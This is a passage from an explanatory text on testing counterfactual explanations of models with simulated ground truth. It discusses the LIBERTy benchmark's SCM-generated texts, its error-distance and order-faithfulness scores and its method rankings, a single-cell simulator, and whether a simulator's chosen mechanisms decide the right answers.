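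The same thing would happen with the patient who smokes and has bronchitis. Suppose her record is a letter that mentions both. An editor told to change only the smoking would leave the bronchitis in, and the model's probability of shortness of breath would stay at 0.9. The reference effect would be 0, although the average effect for patients like her is −0.53 under mechanism 1 and −0.8 under mechanism 2. A plain CBM also leaves bronchitis unchanged, so its estimate would match the reference effect exactly.

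### Texts generated from a known SCM

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replace the human editor with an SCM whose equations they wrote themselves. The SCM produces the concept values, and GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, turns them into a text of about 300 to 350 words. The benchmark has three datasets, each with at least eight variables in its graph:

| Dataset | Text | What the tested model predicts | Pairs |
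|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal or physical | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Not recommended, potential hire or recommended | 998 |

Each pair consists of a text and its counterfactual. One example is a nurse called James, who works in psychiatry. The equation for a nurse's department is:

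D := round(0.5 G + 0.4 R + 0.4 + ε)

G is 1 for men and 0 for women, R is a code for race, which is 0 for James, and ε is random noise. The result is limited to whole numbers from 0 to 3, where 1 means intensive care and 2 means psychiatry. If James's noise is 0.8, his score is 1.7, which rounds to 2. Generating his counterfactual as a woman takes the usual three steps:

1. Abduction looks up the noise that the program recorded when it created James, so there is nothing to infer.
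2. Action sets G to 0.
3. Prediction recomputes everything that depends on gender. The department score falls to 1.2, which rounds to 1, and GPT-4o writes a new interview with a nurse in intensive care.

An editor who changed only the gender would have left the nurse in psychiatry and missed half of the effect on the score that determines the violence label. That score contains the term 0.5 (G + D), so it falls by 0.5 because of gender and by another 0.5 because of the department.

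### Keeping the noise in the text fixed

A language model normally picks each word partly at random. If GPT-4o did this, the two interviews would differ because of chance as well as the changed concept, and nobody could hold the randomness fixed. In an appendix, Toker and colleagues note that random sampling often produces an entirely new story even when only one concept value in the prompt has changed. They therefore use deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word.

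Deterministic decoding always gives the same text for the same concept values, and the texts it gives for different values are generic and repetitive. To add variety, the SCM draws two more noise variables, both of them pieces of text. A persona contains details such as hobbies, motives or family stories, and a template sets the structure of the document. The disease templates, for example, come from 1,310 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask for a diagnosis. The original and its counterfactual share a persona and a template.

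The appendix mentions that one could instead generate several counterfactuals and average their effects, or use a decoding method that controls the sampling noise, as the Gumbel-max approach to language models does.

Even with deterministic decoding, a small change in the prompt can alter unrelated parts of the text. In one example, James says he first trained as a registered nurse before finding his calling as a licensed practical nurse. His female counterpart, with the same persona and type of licence, says she trained as a licensed practical nurse from the start because she wanted to enter the field quickly. In a disease example, removing the patient's slight weakness also added a sentence about how fulfilling she finds her job. These are correct structural counterfactuals by definition, because GPT-4o is part of the structural causal model (SCM), but any change in a model's output caused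 by the added sentence is then counted as an effect of weakness.

Thirteen people checked samples of the texts. They rated the counterfactuals 4.44 out of 5 for how plausibly the same person could have written them in a parallel world, and found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the texts. They found only 84.7% in the CVs, so some of the intended changes may not appear in the text that a model reads.

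### Error distance and order-faithfulness

LIBERTy scores explanation methods on error distance and order-faithfulness. Error distance is the average of the three distances from CEBaB, so 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness measures whether a method ranks effects correctly. Gat and colleagues had proposed it as a condition for any faithful explanation, requiring that if a method rates one change as more influential than another, that change has the larger true effect. Toker and colleagues turned the condition into a score.

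For a given text, take two concept changes, a and b. Let r_a and r_b be their true effects on the model's output and e_a and e_b the effects that the method predicts. Each is a list with one number per class. Order-faithfulness is the share of classes k for which

sign(r_a,k − r_b,k) = sign(e_a,k − e_b,k)

averaged over texts and pairs of changes. Suppose changing a nurse's gender lowers the predicted probability of physical violence by 0.30, and changing her age lowers it by 0.10. A method that predicts falls of 0.06 and 0.02 gets the order right for that class, although both numbers are far too small. Guessing the signs at random would score about 0.5.

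The two measures therefore suit different uses. A developer who wants to know whether gender matters more than experience needs the effects ranked correctly, while estimating how far a patient's risk would have fallen requires an accurate effect size.

### Why the ranking reversed

Toker and colleagues tested the methods on five models. They trained three, DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5, on texts from the benchmark, and prompted Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o without further training. The first two columns of numbers are averages over all five models.

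| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness | Error for DeBERTa-v3 | Error for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Simple matching, as in CEBaB | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Matching on general text similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

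Counterfactuals written by language models had beaten every kind of matching on CEBaB, but here they came last in the table, and their order-faithfulness was no better than chance. The best method looks for texts that have the new concept value and are otherwise similar to the original, as judged by an encoder, a network that turns text into numbers. The encoder was a version of DeBERTa trained to predict the dataset's label. This partly explains the method's low error for DeBERTa-v3, a closely related model trained on the same task. For GPT-4o, the method's lead over simple matching was only 0.05.

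Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to where the correct answers come from. People and language models both make small edits to a text, so language models do well when people write the answers. In LIBERTy, the answers come from equations that the language model has never seen. Matching finds texts that came from the same process as the answers.

The second half of this explanation fits the results better than the first. If language models failed mainly because they didn't know how one concept affects another, simple matching should have failed too, because it selects texts in which every other concept stays the same and so would leave James in psychiatry. Yet matching scored 0.69 on order-faithfulness, against 0.49 for the language model.

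The disease data support the same conclusion. Of the seven symptoms, only light sensitivity and nasal congestion affect another symptom, so most edits don't change any other symptom. The language model's error was highest on this dataset, at 0.67, compared with 0.47 on the interviews and 0.52 on the CVs, even though this should have been the easiest of the three.

Toker and colleagues also compared four prompts on the CV data. They chose one that named the concepts the edit might change and told the model to keep the edited concept's causes fixed. They describe it as the best of the four, but in their results a simpler prompt, which told the model to keep all the other concepts fixed, had lower error (0.54 versus 0.57) and higher order-faithfulness (0.58 versus 0.54).

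Using different language models to write and edit the texts probably contributed to this result. GPT-4o wrote the originals, the correct counterfactuals and the matched texts, while Gemini 1.5 Pro made the edits. A classifier trained on GPT-4o's writing might react to Gemini's style as well as to the edited concept. Repeating the test with the same model writing and editing the texts would help separate these explanations. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also far weaker than current models, and a stronger one might edit more consistently, though it would still have to guess the equations.

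None of the matching methods recovers the noise of the individual case either. They find other people who resemble the person in question, as a doctor might compare the patient with non-smokers whose scans look similar. Their success in LIBERTy is evidence that they estimate a model's reactions reasonably well, but weaker evidence that they can infer what would have happened to James.

### How sensitive are the models to race, gender and age?

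Because the counterfactuals are known, LIBERTy can also measure how strongly each model reacts to a concept. The sensitivity score is the sum of the absolute changes in the model's output probabilities. Toker and colleagues report low sensitivity to demographic concepts for the two models trained on other data. The table gives the scores for workplace violence, with the effect in the SCM for comparison.

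| Model | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, trained on the benchmark | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Effect in the SCM | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 |

They suggest that developers trained Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o to give less weight to such attributes. This may be true, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race in this dataset than the other four models, and more strongly than the SCM warrants. Both models also reacted weakly to some medical symptoms. GPT-4o's score for general weakness in the disease data was 0.22, about the same as its 0.21 for gender in the CV data. A simpler explanation is that neither model had seen the benchmark's training texts, so they could not have learned how much each concept matters in this artificial world.

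### Simulated cells that share their noise

Andersson and colleagues use the same approach to test their concept-based model of single cells. Nobody can measure one cell both with and without a treatment, so they wrote a simulator that generates a cell's gene activity from its tissue, cell type, concepts and noise. Running it twice with the same noise and different concepts gives a cell and its true counterfactual.

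They generated three datasets, each with 20,000 cells and 5,000 genes, and left some combinations of concept and cell type out of the training data. They measured error as the mean squared difference between predicted and true gene activity. Their model beat an earlier concept-based generator in every setting, including when they deliberately mislabelled, removed or duplicated concepts.

Andersson and colleagues also used the simulated answers to choose their model. They tried 432 configurations on one of the datasets and kept the one that predicted counterfactuals best. This is a sensible use of a simulator, but the chosen configuration suits that simulator's mechanisms. The simulator and the model also both separate a cell's noise from its concepts, so a test in which noise and concepts were entangled would be harder.

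On real cells, they could compare only groups. They told the model a cell's broad type but hid its subtype, then edited untreated cells of one subtype and compared them with real treated cells of that subtype. The score is the distance between these two groups divided by the distance from the real treated cells to the most similar group in the training data. A score below 1 means the edited cells were closer to the real treated cells than that training group was. For immune cells treated with interferon, the best version of the model scored below 1 for five of seven cell types, while the earlier generator did so for one.

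Hiding the subtype makes this a stricter test than comparing whole cell types, because the model has to preserve an unlabelled property. Within a subtype, however, the score does not depend on which untreated cell is matched to which treated cell. If a model paired the least active untreated cells with the most active treated ones, the group as a whole could still look right. Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy for groups does not guarantee accuracy for individual cells, so they also used simulated data.

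### Who decides the right answer?

The main objection to simulated truth is that whoever writes the simulator chooses the mechanisms, and therefore the answers. In LIBERTy, each equation adds noise to a weighted sum of the causes and rounds the result. A similar simulator for smoking and bronchitis would make a person ill whenever the sum passed a threshold. If smoking raised the sum, everyone who would be ill as a non-smoker would also be ill as a smoker, as under mechanism 1. The answer for the patient would then be 1/3, whereas a simulator based on mechanism 2 would give 0.

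Some choices in LIBERTy are largely arbitrary. The department equation treats race as a number, with African American as 0, Hispanic as 1, White as 2 and Asian as 3. Each step adds 0.4 to the score, so numbering the groups in another order would change the counterfactuals. Toker and colleagues based their graphs on published studies and statistics, but those sources do not determine the equations.

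LIBERTy responds that the SCM need not match the real world, because the benchmark measures whether an explanation describes the tested model. A model may have learned real causes, artificial ones or mere correlations, and a faithful explanation should reflect whichever it uses. This answers the complaint that the nurses are unrealistic, but it does not fully answer the objection about mechanisms, because the effect for one person depends on the text that would have existed as well as on the model that receives it. If two simulators produced the same data through different mechanisms, the tested models and explanation methods would receive the same texts, but the correct effect for James could still differ. Average effects would not differ, so LIBERTy's rankings of concepts across a dataset are less vulnerable to this problem than its scores for individual texts.

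A more general defence is that a method that fails when the mechanisms are known cannot be trusted when they are unknown. We can test how far this argument holds by scoring four models on whether each smoker with bronchitis would have been ill without smoking. The table gives each model's average squared error, where the true outcome is 1 for ill and 0 for healthy.

| Model's answer | Simulator with mechanism 1 | Simulator with mechanism 2 | Human edit that keeps bronchitis |
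|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM: 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Population rate: 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Mechanism 1: 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Mechanism 2: 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.00 |

The plain CBM, whose answer lies outside the bounds, comes last under both simulators, so the defence works against it. But the CBM gets a perfect score under the human edit.

The defence does not work against the other three models. Under each simulator, the model that shares its mechanism ranks first. When the simulator uses mechanism 2, the population rate, which ignores that the patient was ill, beats mechanism 1. A poor score here may mean only that the model and the simulator rest on different assumptions that both fit the data.

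A simulator can avoid much of this problem because its designer can write several mechanisms that produce the same data. Evaluators could run each method on all of them and report its worst score as well as its average. Neither LIBERTy nor the cell simulator varies its mechanisms this way, though LIBERTy's published equations make this straightforward to try.
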